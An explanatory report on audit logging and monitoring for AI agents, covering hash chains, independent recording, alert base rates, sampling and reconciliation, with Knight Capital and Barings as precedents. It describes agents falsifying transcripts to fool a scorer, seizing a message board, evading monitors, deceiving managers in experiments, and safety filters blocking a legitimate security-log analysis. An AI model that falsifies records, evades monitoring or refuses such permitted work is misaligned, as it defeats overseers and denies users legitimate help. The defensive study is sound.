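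These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.

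Many AI agents will fall outside these rules even then. The National Law Review's list of stand-alone uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not purchasing. So the manufacturer would probably have no duty under the Act to log its purchasing agent's orders, though it would if it used an agent to rank job applicants. For most business agents, the organisation, and ultimately its board, therefore decides what to record.

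Article 26 also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof. It recommends evidence of who reviewed the system, what they could decide, what would make them intervene and to whom they would escalate a problem. Keeping such evidence is sensible for any agent, whatever the law requires. A log that names Brandt as approver is stronger evidence if the company can also show that Brandt had the authority to refuse.

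More detailed advice on agents came out of an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with contributors from AI companies, government institutes and universities. The contributors want companies that build agents to log inputs, tool calls with their settings, outputs and outcomes. Organisations that use agents should adapt the logging to their own work, protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep their combined record coherent. For the manufacturer, that means the purchasing agent's operator is also responsible for linking the packaging sub-agents' log entries to the rest of the record.

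The Singapore advice also calls for records of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and information that influenced it. Nian and colleagues ask for less, concentrating on actions that a rule might cover. Written reasoning can help an investigator understand, for instance, why the agent trusted a certificate on a supplier's own web page. But an agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so a record of its reasoning can't replace a record of who approved what and when.

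### What a full record costs

Storage is the smallest expense for most organisations. Khan and K S reduced 76.1 MB of raw session records to a 15.2 MB structured log, with 42,398 entries covering more than five months of one developer's work. If each of the purchasing agent's 4,000 monthly orders produced ten entries of the same average size, a month's log would take up about 14 MB, less than a handful of phone photographs.

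The log is small partly because Khan and K S left out the text of file edits and commands, recording only that an agent made them. This protects privacy but makes the record less complete. In the same format, the purchasing agent's log would show that the agent emailed a supplier on a certain day, but not that it promised a year's business, which is the detail most likely to matter in a dispute.

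Keeping the content means keeping personal data, because suppliers' emails contain names, phone numbers and sometimes remarks about someone's illness or holiday. For high-risk systems, datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for deciding how long to store logs. The purchasing agent's operator would probably need a different justification for storing them. Nian and colleagues list ways to reduce the conflict with privacy, such as redacting entries or restricting who may read them, but admit they have not established which of these would leave enough for an audit.

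Logs can also contain passwords and access keys. In the sessions that Khan and K S studied, 1,326 raw records contained text that looked like a credential. The developer wrote only 44 of these. The agent wrote another 654 and passed such text to tools in the remaining 628. Many were probably false matches or repeats, since there were only 208 more certain matches, involving five different keys. But an intruder needs only one working key, and people who read audit logs often shouldn't have access to it. Khan and K S therefore filter each entry before storing it, and they found no credentials in the finished log.

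The hardest part of keeping logs may be finding the time to read them, as OpenAI found with its 50 petabytes of old logs. Structural rules reduce the reading. If the log has the necessary fields, software can check 4,000 orders against ten rules almost instantly, and people need to read only the breaches and the cases the software can't decide. The simplest way to design a log is therefore to list the organisation's rules and record the fields needed to check each one.

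A log designed only around today's rules will fail when somebody asks a question the rules don't cover, as with the lapsed certificate. A reasonable compromise is to keep the structured fields for years and the full text of emails and commands for a shorter time, in a separate store that few people can open. The full text still has to be kept for longer than the organisation usually takes to notice a problem. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare case, so a store that deleted everything after 30 days would have been no use.

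## Protecting the record from the unit it describes

A log with every necessary field is still of little use if the agent can change the entries. Suppose S. Brandt approved order 88213 at 11:05, too late under the company's rule, but the log shows 10:15. Somebody may have changed the time a week after the approval screen stored it correctly, or the agent itself may have written 10:15 in the approval field from the start.

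A false entry looks the same to an auditor whether it was changed later or was false when the agent wrote it. The auditor can detect a later change if someone took a fingerprint of the record beforehand. But an entry that was false from the start has no true version to compare with, so to prevent this, something other than the agent has to write the record.

### How a hash chain reveals later changes

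A hash is a short value that a fixed rule calculates from a longer piece of data. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

A toy version is simple enough to work by hand. It starts at 7 and applies this rule to the amount of each order:

h(new) = (31 × h(old) + amount) mod 1000

"Mod 1000" means keeping only the last three digits. Orders of £412, £95 and £230 give:

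| Amount | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| £412 | 31 × 7 + 412 = 629 | 629 |
| £95 | 31 × 629 + 95 = 19,594 | 594 |
| £230 | 31 × 594 + 230 = 18,644 | 644 |

If someone later changes £95 to £59, the second value becomes 558 and the third becomes 528, even though the third order is the same. An auditor who repeats the calculation and gets 528 instead of the stored 644 knows that the log has changed.

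The toy rule is easy to fool. It ignores thousands, so an order of £1,095 gives the same value as one of £95. A forger who has changed £95 to £59 can restore the last value to 644 by changing £230 to £346. Real systems therefore use cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value, so a forger can't hide one change by making another.

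A better function doesn't help if the forger can also rewrite the stored values. Because the rule isn't secret, someone with write access to the whole log can change £95 to £59, replace the stored values 594 and 644 with 558 and 528, and leave a chain that passes every check.

The manufacturer can prevent this by sending the last value to an outsider, such as its audit firm, at the end of each day. The firm holds 644, but the rewritten log ends with the value 528, and the forger can't reach the firm's copy. The firm needs only that number, so the manufacturer doesn't have to share its orders.

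A deposit protects only the entries that came before it. With one deposit a day, an agent that places 4,000 orders a month could, at any given time, rewrite the records of up to about 133 orders unnoticed. Hourly deposits cut this to five or six. A mismatch doesn't show what the original entry was, so the manufacturer also needs a backup copy.

Nian and colleagues use a four-level scale that ranks a hash chain above an append-only log, in which the software prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, and below signed records. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

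A signature protects the record only if the purchasing agent cannot use the signing key. Otherwise, the agent can alter an entry and sign the new version. OpenAI's agents started using signatures themselves in July 2026, because any agent could post on their message board under any name. According to the LessWrong post *The agents used better integrity primitives*, one agent began signing its most important instructions during the attack on Hugging Face, and other agents checked the signature. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted the public keys needed for these checks.

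### A false entry in a perfect chain

If the purchasing agent places an order for £950 but records it as £95, the chain still runs 629, 594, 644. The value at the audit firm matches, and a year later the manufacturer can prove that nobody has changed the entry, even though it was wrong from the beginning. The chain also stays intact if the agent never records an order at all. It could even mislead readers, who may take the word "verified" beside an entry to mean that the entry is correct.

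The manufacturer therefore needs records from places that the agent's actions pass through but that the agent doesn't control.

| Who writes the entry | What it captures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own account of the order | The agent can leave things out or invent them |
| The ordering system | The order as the system received it | It misses promises made by email |
| A gateway in front of the tools | Every request, including refused ones | It misses actions that take another route, and a request may not succeed |
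| The supplier or the bank | What reached the outside world | It arrives later, and each party sees only its own dealings |

Aegis, the gateway that Nian and colleagues tested, writes its record before the tool runs, so an agent can't act first and write a favourable entry afterwards. The supplier keeps its own files, so nothing the agent does inside the company can alter an invoice held there.

For order 88213, the ordering system should log the amount and the approval screen should log the time of Brandt's approval. Neither the agent nor its owner, R. Hughes, should have a login that can write to either log. Hughes would have to explain a breach and so has a motive to alter the record. The agent's own report of the order is still worth keeping, stored separately and clearly labelled, because a difference between it and the logs may be the first sign that something is wrong.

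### Falsified transcripts in the July 2026 incident

OpenAI recorded its agents independently during the July incident, but the agents still got false entries into the record. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. In at least 96 transcripts, the agent had falsified a tool call, so the transcript showed a false action or result.

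That is 7.4 per cent of the transcripts, in line with METR's "over 7%". METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some cases that the researchers found by other means. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and the transcripts came almost entirely from those that had used the message board or shown other signs of the intrusion, so the figure is not a rate for OpenAI's agents in general.

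The falsifications METR found were all small, obvious trials, such as a harmless command followed by a word the command could not have produced. METR also looked for subtler cases and for agents that had disguised a large piece of work, and found none. It accepts that a good enough forgery might not be visible in a transcript, but it would have expected to see some cases between the obvious and the undetectable.

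The agents apparently aimed to get a passing score. They had worked out the answers to their tasks in a forbidden way, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it, though OpenAI ran no such check. Wherever the agents gave a reason for tampering in the cases METR saw, it was to deceive the scorer. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about deceiving people, and the clearest examples concerned outsiders, such as a harmless-sounding description attached to a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' motive but less so about the reliability of the record, because an investigator would have read the same transcript that the agents were preparing for the scorer.

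The UN-mandated panel's description, that agents falsified their own activity logs, covers two kinds of falsification, only one of which affected the transcripts. Agents often edited log files in their own working environments. These edits didn't change the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by another mechanism, and most of the agents that considered this realised it. The false tool calls did reach the transcripts, because the agents had taken over part of the system that ran their commands and reported the results, and the recorder stored what that system passed on. Protecting a log therefore requires keeping both the log file and whatever feeds it out of the agent's reach.

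Many agents tried to change earlier entries in the real transcripts, but METR found none that succeeded. To test whether the transcripts were complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It traced 93 to the exact action and six more to an agent or to a script an agent had left running. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because resets of the agents' environments had wiped recent history. One agent remarked in its written reasoning on messages that it had evidently posted but did not remember sending.

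The board was a weaker record than the transcripts because agents had gained administrator control of the service that hosted it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered anything important, but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of the board's contents each day, the researchers could have checked for alterations.

METR acknowledges that its reliance on AI analysts also weakens its findings. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

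### Experiments on agents that conceal things from a manager

Researchers have mostly used invented situations to study whether an agent would deceive the person it reports to. In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm. The model received an inside tip about a merger, traded on it, and left the tip out of its report to its manager, though it had not been instructed to lie. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes the experiment and doubts some of the conclusions people have drawn from it.

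In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario with seven freely available models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, all well behind today's best. They varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and the pressure from mild to a threat to the firm's survival, and ran each combination 100 times. They also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and reported it. Another AI model judged the results.

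| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip and kept up the story when asked directly | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams kept up a false story about twice as often as single agents, mostly because working in a team made these models much more likely to break the rule by trading on the tip. Dividing the second row by the first shows that, once they had traded, single agents kept up a false story in 88 per cent of cases and teams in 91 per cent.

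Under the strongest pressure, teams instructed to behave ethically still kept up the deception in 80 per cent of runs. Extra training in honesty, using examples unrelated to trading, cut this to 3 per cent, so the habit can evidently be changed, at least in these models and this scenario.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on more ordinary office tasks in which something was broken or missing. The agents often guessed a result, swapped in a different source or fabricated a file instead of reporting the problem. Telling them in the prompt not to do this helped only a little. This kind of concealment is probably more relevant to the manufacturer, whose agent is far more likely to come across a supplier's broken web page than a secret merger.

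Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. Apollo's results are the most recent on a leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent) of a simulated research task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a human or withheld a correction when Apollo questioned it afterwards.

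Apollo itself puts little weight on the large drop from 36 per cent. In 41.1 per cent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting it reports, and 50.6 per cent at the highest, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work. In the trading scenario, a model may instead behave worse than it would at work, because it is playing the crooked trader that the story seems to call for.

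Shkolnikov pursues this second doubt by imagining a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and then denies it, and a researcher who looked only at the outcome would call it deceitful. To go beyond the outcome, he repeated part of the trading scenario with two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured which answer each model favoured before it gave one.

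Both models leaned more towards concealment when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Random choices would show no such difference, so the models were responding to whether the lie could work. The size of the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question, and under one wording the effect nearly vanished for Qwen. He also found that giving a model a motive to conceal had much less effect than explicitly telling it to conceal. He concludes that nobody has yet shown that an aim to conceal originates in the model rather than in its instructions or training data.

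Whether the agent intended to deceive matters for theories of AI but less for a board, which has a false report in either case. Some newer tests leave intention aside. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares an agent's report with a time-ordered record of what its tools did, and counts honestly reported failures separately from misleading reports. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reruns the grading of a task and flags any claim of success that the new result disproves. It states that this proves the report false but does not prove that the agent knew. The manufacturer could use the same method on its purchasing agent if it has a record the agent did not write.

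Artificial scenarios can show that a model is capable of hiding something from a manager, and which circumstances make this more or less likely, but not how often it happens in a purchasing department. The figures of 31 per cent and 0.17 per cent therefore don't belong in a risk register. But an organisation can decide who writes the log without knowing the rate. Independent recording is inexpensive, and it is equally useful whether an agent lies or is mistaken.

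### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. In the July incident, this text was among the most useful evidence investigators had. The agents did not seem to be trying to disguise it, even while they tampered with the record of their actions. METR could tell from it that they intended to fool a scorer. It also showed that between three and six of them had considered alerting a human and dropped the idea, which a record of their actions would not show.

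Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Shkolnikov told two models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE", then asked them later which one they had chosen. They named an option, but every run had been identical until that question, so the runs could not have contained different choices. When he wrote a choice into the text beforehand, both models reported it correctly in all 160 cases. Similarly, an agent that explains on Friday why it picked a supplier on Monday may be making up the reason, unless it can still read its reasoning from Monday.

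Even the reasoning a model writes as it works is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model did and why. OpenAI measures it by having a second model answer questions about the first model's work, using the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or everything together.

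The observer did worse on Astra than on its predecessor at most reasoning lengths when it saw only the reasoning. It generally also did worse when it saw everything together, which is what OpenAI's own monitoring system uses, but it did better when it saw only the actions. The declines seem to be mainly because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning, but it remained in two tests. In those tests, something the testers had added to the task changed Astra's answers, and Astra justified those answers in its reasoning without mentioning the addition's influence.

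The better result for actions also needs careful interpretation. In some tests, Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, both models covertly passed on the same confidential figures, and the observer caught Astra more often because it hid them more clumsily.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could deliberately mislead an observer. The model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to, and learning that a monitor was present could be enough to make it shorten its reasoning. Its score for controlling what its reasoning looks like rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI stresses that its concerns rest largely on tests in which it had asked the model to hide. That caveat is fair for deliberate evasion, but the reasoning also became shorter and less informative in tests where nobody had asked for that.

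OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions. It still concludes that auditors need techniques "beyond examining the model’s chain of thought". Several of its researchers had already co-signed a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The commentary *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. One new model is weak evidence for that timescale, but OpenAI itself warns that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less able to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

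For now, the manufacturer should keep the reasoning and treat it according to its content. If the purchasing agent writes that it is splitting an order to stay under the £5,000 limit, that is a strong lead, and somebody should look at the orders the same day. If it writes that it chose a supplier on price, that is only its own account and doesn't rule out wrongdoing. An empty reasoning field means very little, since Astra often leaves the field empty on harmless work.

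The manufacturer may not be allowed to read the agent's reasoning at all. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model. A company that buys an agent should ask before signing whether the vendor will release the reasoning behind a disputed order. If the vendor won't, the company must be able to settle the dispute using only the entries written by the ordering system, the gateway and the supplier.

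## Finding unauthorised actions in the record

Once the manufacturer has a record that its purchasing agent can't alter, it still has to find the unauthorised orders in it. Organisations mostly do this in three ways, each of which can miss something that another would find quickly. In live monitoring, software checks each action as it happens and raises an alert about anything suspicious. In sampling, a person reads some of the actions closely. Reconciliation means comparing the agent's own record with evidence the agent does not control, such as suppliers' invoices.

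### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of these are bad. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises

10 × 0.90 = 9 true alerts, and

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Only about one alert in 1,100 is true. If staff read 200 randomly chosen alerts a day, they find on average 200 × 9 / 10,009 = 0.18 true cases a day, or one every five or six days. The agents take more than 50 bad actions in that time. In about four working weeks out of ten, the staff find nothing, and they might understandably decide that the monitor is broken.

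The monitor is working as its makers intended, but there are so many harmless actions that even a small error rate produces thousands of false alerts. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Let *b* be the share of actions that are bad (the base rate), *t* the share of bad actions that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. The share of alerts that are true is then

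*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here *b* is only 0.00001, so the result depends heavily on *f*.

| Monitor | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | True cases found by reading up to 200 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.18 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 9 |
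| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 5 | 100 | 5 |

Raising the catch rate to 100% barely helps. With the monitor that misses half the bad actions, staff find almost 28 times as many cases as with the original one, because they have time to read everything it flags. Anyone buying a monitor should therefore ask about false alarms before how much it catches. The catch rate still matters, because the missed actions could all be of one kind, such as copying customer data, and staff would never see an alert about it.

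A million actions a day is a modest assumption for a large AI laboratory. Anthropic has roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any given time, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. If each took one action a minute, they would take about 43 million a day.

### Choosing which alerts to read

A monitor can usually score each alert by how serious it looks, so staff can read the highest-scoring ones first instead of choosing at random. If the day's 200 highest-scoring alerts include six of the nine true ones, staff who read those 200 will find six cases that day.

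The other three true cases are among 9,809 alerts that nobody opens. Reading 20 more of these a day at random would find one true case in a little over five months, far too slow to show whether the scores are reliable. A better test is for someone outside the monitoring team to plant harmless imitations of bad actions and count how many reach the top 200. OpenAI learned in September that its system had scored some real cases too low.

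Staff can also group alerts by agent. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day. An ordinary agent sets off about ten false alerts a day, but an agent that takes all ten bad actions sets off about 19 alerts. If staff check only agents with 15 or more alerts, they have just over 80 to check, and the agent that took the bad actions is among them about nine days in ten. This works much less well if ten different agents take one bad action each, because each sets off only about one more alert than usual. Agents that divide the work, as OpenAI's did through their message board, are harder to find this way.

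Combining different kinds of signal reduces the number of alerts further. A second monitor might have the same error rates but watch network traffic instead of the text of commands. Both monitors would flag about eight of the ten bad actions and only about 100 harmless ones, and staff could read all these alerts in half a day. This assumes that the monitors make unrelated mistakes, but a routine software update might set off both. If the second monitor also flagged a tenth of the first one's false alarms, staff would have 1,000 false alerts again.

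Another way to address the base-rate problem is to have an AI model read every alert before a person does. If the model dismisses 98 per cent of the false alerts and passes on eight of the nine true ones, people receive about 208 alerts a day, eight of them true. This saves staff time but uses computing power. Scripps News reports that Anthropic devotes between 6 and 12 per cent of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task.

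An AI reviewer may also side with the agent it is reading about, as METR's AI analysts often did, so people should reread some of the alerts it dismisses. The reviewer should preferably use a different model from the agent.

### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Better alerts don't help if nobody is responsible for reading them. Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The fullest official account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

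Knight had updated its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg originally used a counter to stop once a customer's order was filled, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

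From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on this warning. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The emails also concerned different orders, which customers had placed for trading before the market opened.

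The SEC calls the emails a "potential opportunity" to find the fault, which seems fair. Most recipients would probably have made little of the reference to a function Knight had retired nine years earlier, even if they had read it. Software could have used the reference more easily. An alert for any message that named the function would probably have produced very few false alarms.

Senior staff noticed a problem after the market opened. Positions were building up in what Knight called the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, raise alerts or stop orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. Staff then removed the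 new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well. The loss averaged more than $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident the previous October, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data in the live market. The SEC found that Knight made changes to stop that error recurring but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

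### How Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion

Hugging Face's monitoring worked better in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses an AI model to sort its security signals and separate real problems from "the daily noise". The company found the intrusion through several matching signals.

The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents worked out the order of the attack, listed the passwords and keys it had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a freely available model it could run on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials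 in the log from leaving the company. Any organisation that plans to use AI reviewers should test them on logs containing real attack commands before it needs them.

This is the company's own account, published within days of the attack and before it knew whose agents were responsible. The account also implies a weakness. After the intrusion, which spread over a weekend, Hugging Face improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which presumably did not happen this time.

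Hugging Face also had an easier task than OpenAI. An intruder moving between its internal servers had no legitimate reason to be there, so each signal was suspicious in itself. At OpenAI, similar signals came from agents taking part in a hacking test.

### How much agent activity the monitors cover

The calculations so far assume that a monitor sees every action. METR examined how far AI laboratories can rely on their monitoring in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, the month OpenAI's agents started their message board. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the work.

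METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running "without human knowledge or permission". The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. That is reassuring only if the company is already investigating, which it would not do unless something had made it suspicious. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

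The companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but METR found that the systems varied in quality. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by making up results or trying to hide what they had done. METR collected the incidents from published reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. They show that such behaviour occurs at several companies, but not how often, and they can't include incidents that nobody noticed.

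METR's summary gives no figure for how much of the four companies' agent activity went without human review. A narrower estimate, for OpenAI alone, came in October. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that about 75 to 94 per cent of the company's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. With that coverage, the monitor in the example would catch between 68 and 85 per cent of bad actions instead of 90, if the bad actions were spread evenly across the traffic, which they may well not be.

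The eligible traffic is what software could check. People are bound to read a far smaller share in any company with this many agents. In the example, staff who read 200 alerts a day look at 0.02 per cent of the million actions.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. These records would also help a company estimate its monitor's catch rate, which requires a list of known bad actions to test the monitor against.

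### What a sample can find

A monitor looks for what its designers expected, whereas a person reading a random sample may notice something nobody thought of. But some breaches don't show in any single action. Suppose the manufacturer never built its monthly cap, and the purchasing agent has placed the 60 split orders of £4,500, taking one supplier's total past the board's £250,000 limit. A reviewer reads 40 of the month's 4,000 orders, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 60 is among them is about

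1 − (3,940 / 4,000)⁴⁰ = 0.45.

So nearly half the time, the reviewer reads at least one of these orders and approves it, because it looks compliant on its own. The total doesn't exceed £250,000 until the 56th order, so a random sample would have to cover about 93 per cent of all orders to contain 56 of the 60 on average. The reviewer would see the breach immediately by adding up the month's orders by supplier.

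The totals would not reveal the 48 orders to the supplier with the lapsed safety certificate, because those orders broke no limit. A sample of 40 orders has a 38 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and one is enough to reveal the lapse if the reviewer checks the certificate with the body that issued it. If the agent keeps buying from that supplier at the same rate, taking a sample each month for six months raises the chance to 94 per cent.

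Random sampling is a poor way to find a single rare event. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one bad order among 4,000, a reviewer would have to read 3,800. In the company whose agents take a million actions a day, staff who read 200 a day at random would find a bad one about every 500 days. Reading the same number of alerts at random, even from the noisy monitor, would find bad actions 90 times as often.

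Random samples are more useful for estimating how common a fault is. If a reviewer reads 300 random orders and finds no pricing errors, the manufacturer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of orders have one. With 4,000 orders a month, almost 40 could still have errors.

### Comparing the log with outside evidence

If the agent never recorded an order, a reviewer or monitor working from the log will not find it. The manufacturer has to check other records, such as suppliers' invoices. Suppose the log shows 4,000 orders for a month in which suppliers send 3,985 invoices. Software matches 3,970 of the invoices to orders by order number and amount, leaving 30 orders without a matching invoice and 15 invoices without a matching order.

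Most of the 30 orders without a matching invoice are probably still on their way. The 15 invoices without a matching order need more attention because, although some may contain typing errors, others may come from orders the agent never logged or promises it made by email. The £950 order that the agent recorded as £95 would leave one item in each group, because the amounts don't match. The manufacturer has to compare in both directions, because an employee who only looked for the invoice for each logged order would miss invoices for unlogged ones.

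Reconciliation misses actions that leave no trace outside the company, such as an agent reading the payroll files. It also misses an order that the company should never have placed if the supplier invoices for exactly that amount. It finds other problems late, since an invoice may arrive weeks after the order. Because this delay could innocently explain any difference, an unmatched item can stay on the list for months while everyone assumes it will be resolved without their help. Each unmatched item needs a named person who must explain it by a set date.

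Knight Capital lacked a simple control of this kind. The SEC notes that the company did not compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Another part of its software had recorded that the 212 customer orders were complete, but this information did not reach the router. The router was sending orders too fast for a person to make the comparison in time, so software would have had to make it and stop the router.

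### Account 88888 at Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995 after its Singapore futures subsidiary ran up huge losses. The official inquiry published its findings that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarised them for Parliament in a statement printed in Hansard (1995). Nick Leeson, who ran the subsidiary, declined to take part in the inquiry, and his solicitors said its conclusions were inaccurate in various respects.

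Leeson's authorised job was to exploit small price differences between the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. Barings regarded this as low-risk because he was not supposed to bet on which way prices would move. He did so anyway, on a large scale, and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888. The Herald reports that he concealed the trading partly by keeping the account from London, sending false reports and making false accounting entries. The cumulative loss was more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later and £827 million by the time of the collapse. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the group's recorded capital at the end of 1994 was about £350 million, and its draft accounts for that year showed a profit of £102 million.

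Leeson could keep this up because he made the trades and also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for them. He was in the same position as an agent that writes its own log. Barings' internal auditors warned in 1994 that the arrangement was a "significant general risk", as The Independent reported, and recommended that he give up the back office. Barings did not carry out the recommendation.

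Leeson could falsify the paperwork, but he still needed real money. A futures exchange makes traders deposit cash, called margin, and demands more when their positions lose value. Leeson got most of this money from London. Clarke told Parliament that Barings sent it without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with any known trading position. Managers generally seem to have believed they were lending to clients. Nobody asked why, in that case, they had lent more than £300 million against only about £31 million in client collateral.

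The managers had some excuse. The Reserve Bank of Australia points out that the authorised business also involved exceptionally large positions, spread over two countries and four subsidiaries, so large requests for cash did not look strange. Comparing each request with the last would have shown only a growing business. The managers needed to compare the requests with the trades, which Clarke said should have shown them that the information they were getting was meaningless.

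Barings also had evidence that Leeson did not control. An official Singapore inquiry found that the company received details of margin calls on all its Singapore trades every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. On 5 January 1995 the Singapore exchange asked Barings' futures operation about a $100 million discrepancy in margin payments on account 88888. It got no proper explanation, The Independent reported, so an official wrote to Simon Jones, Barings' chief operating officer in Asia, on 11 January, almost seven weeks before the bank collapsed.

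By then Barings intended to reconcile the Singapore accounts. A manager named Hawes had pointed out that somebody still needed to check the supposed loans to clients. Barings gave the task to Jones and Leeson, according to the administrators' investigators, as reported in The Independent. The investigators also found that Leeson had meanwhile told staff to shred one copy of the statements for account 88888 and give him the other.

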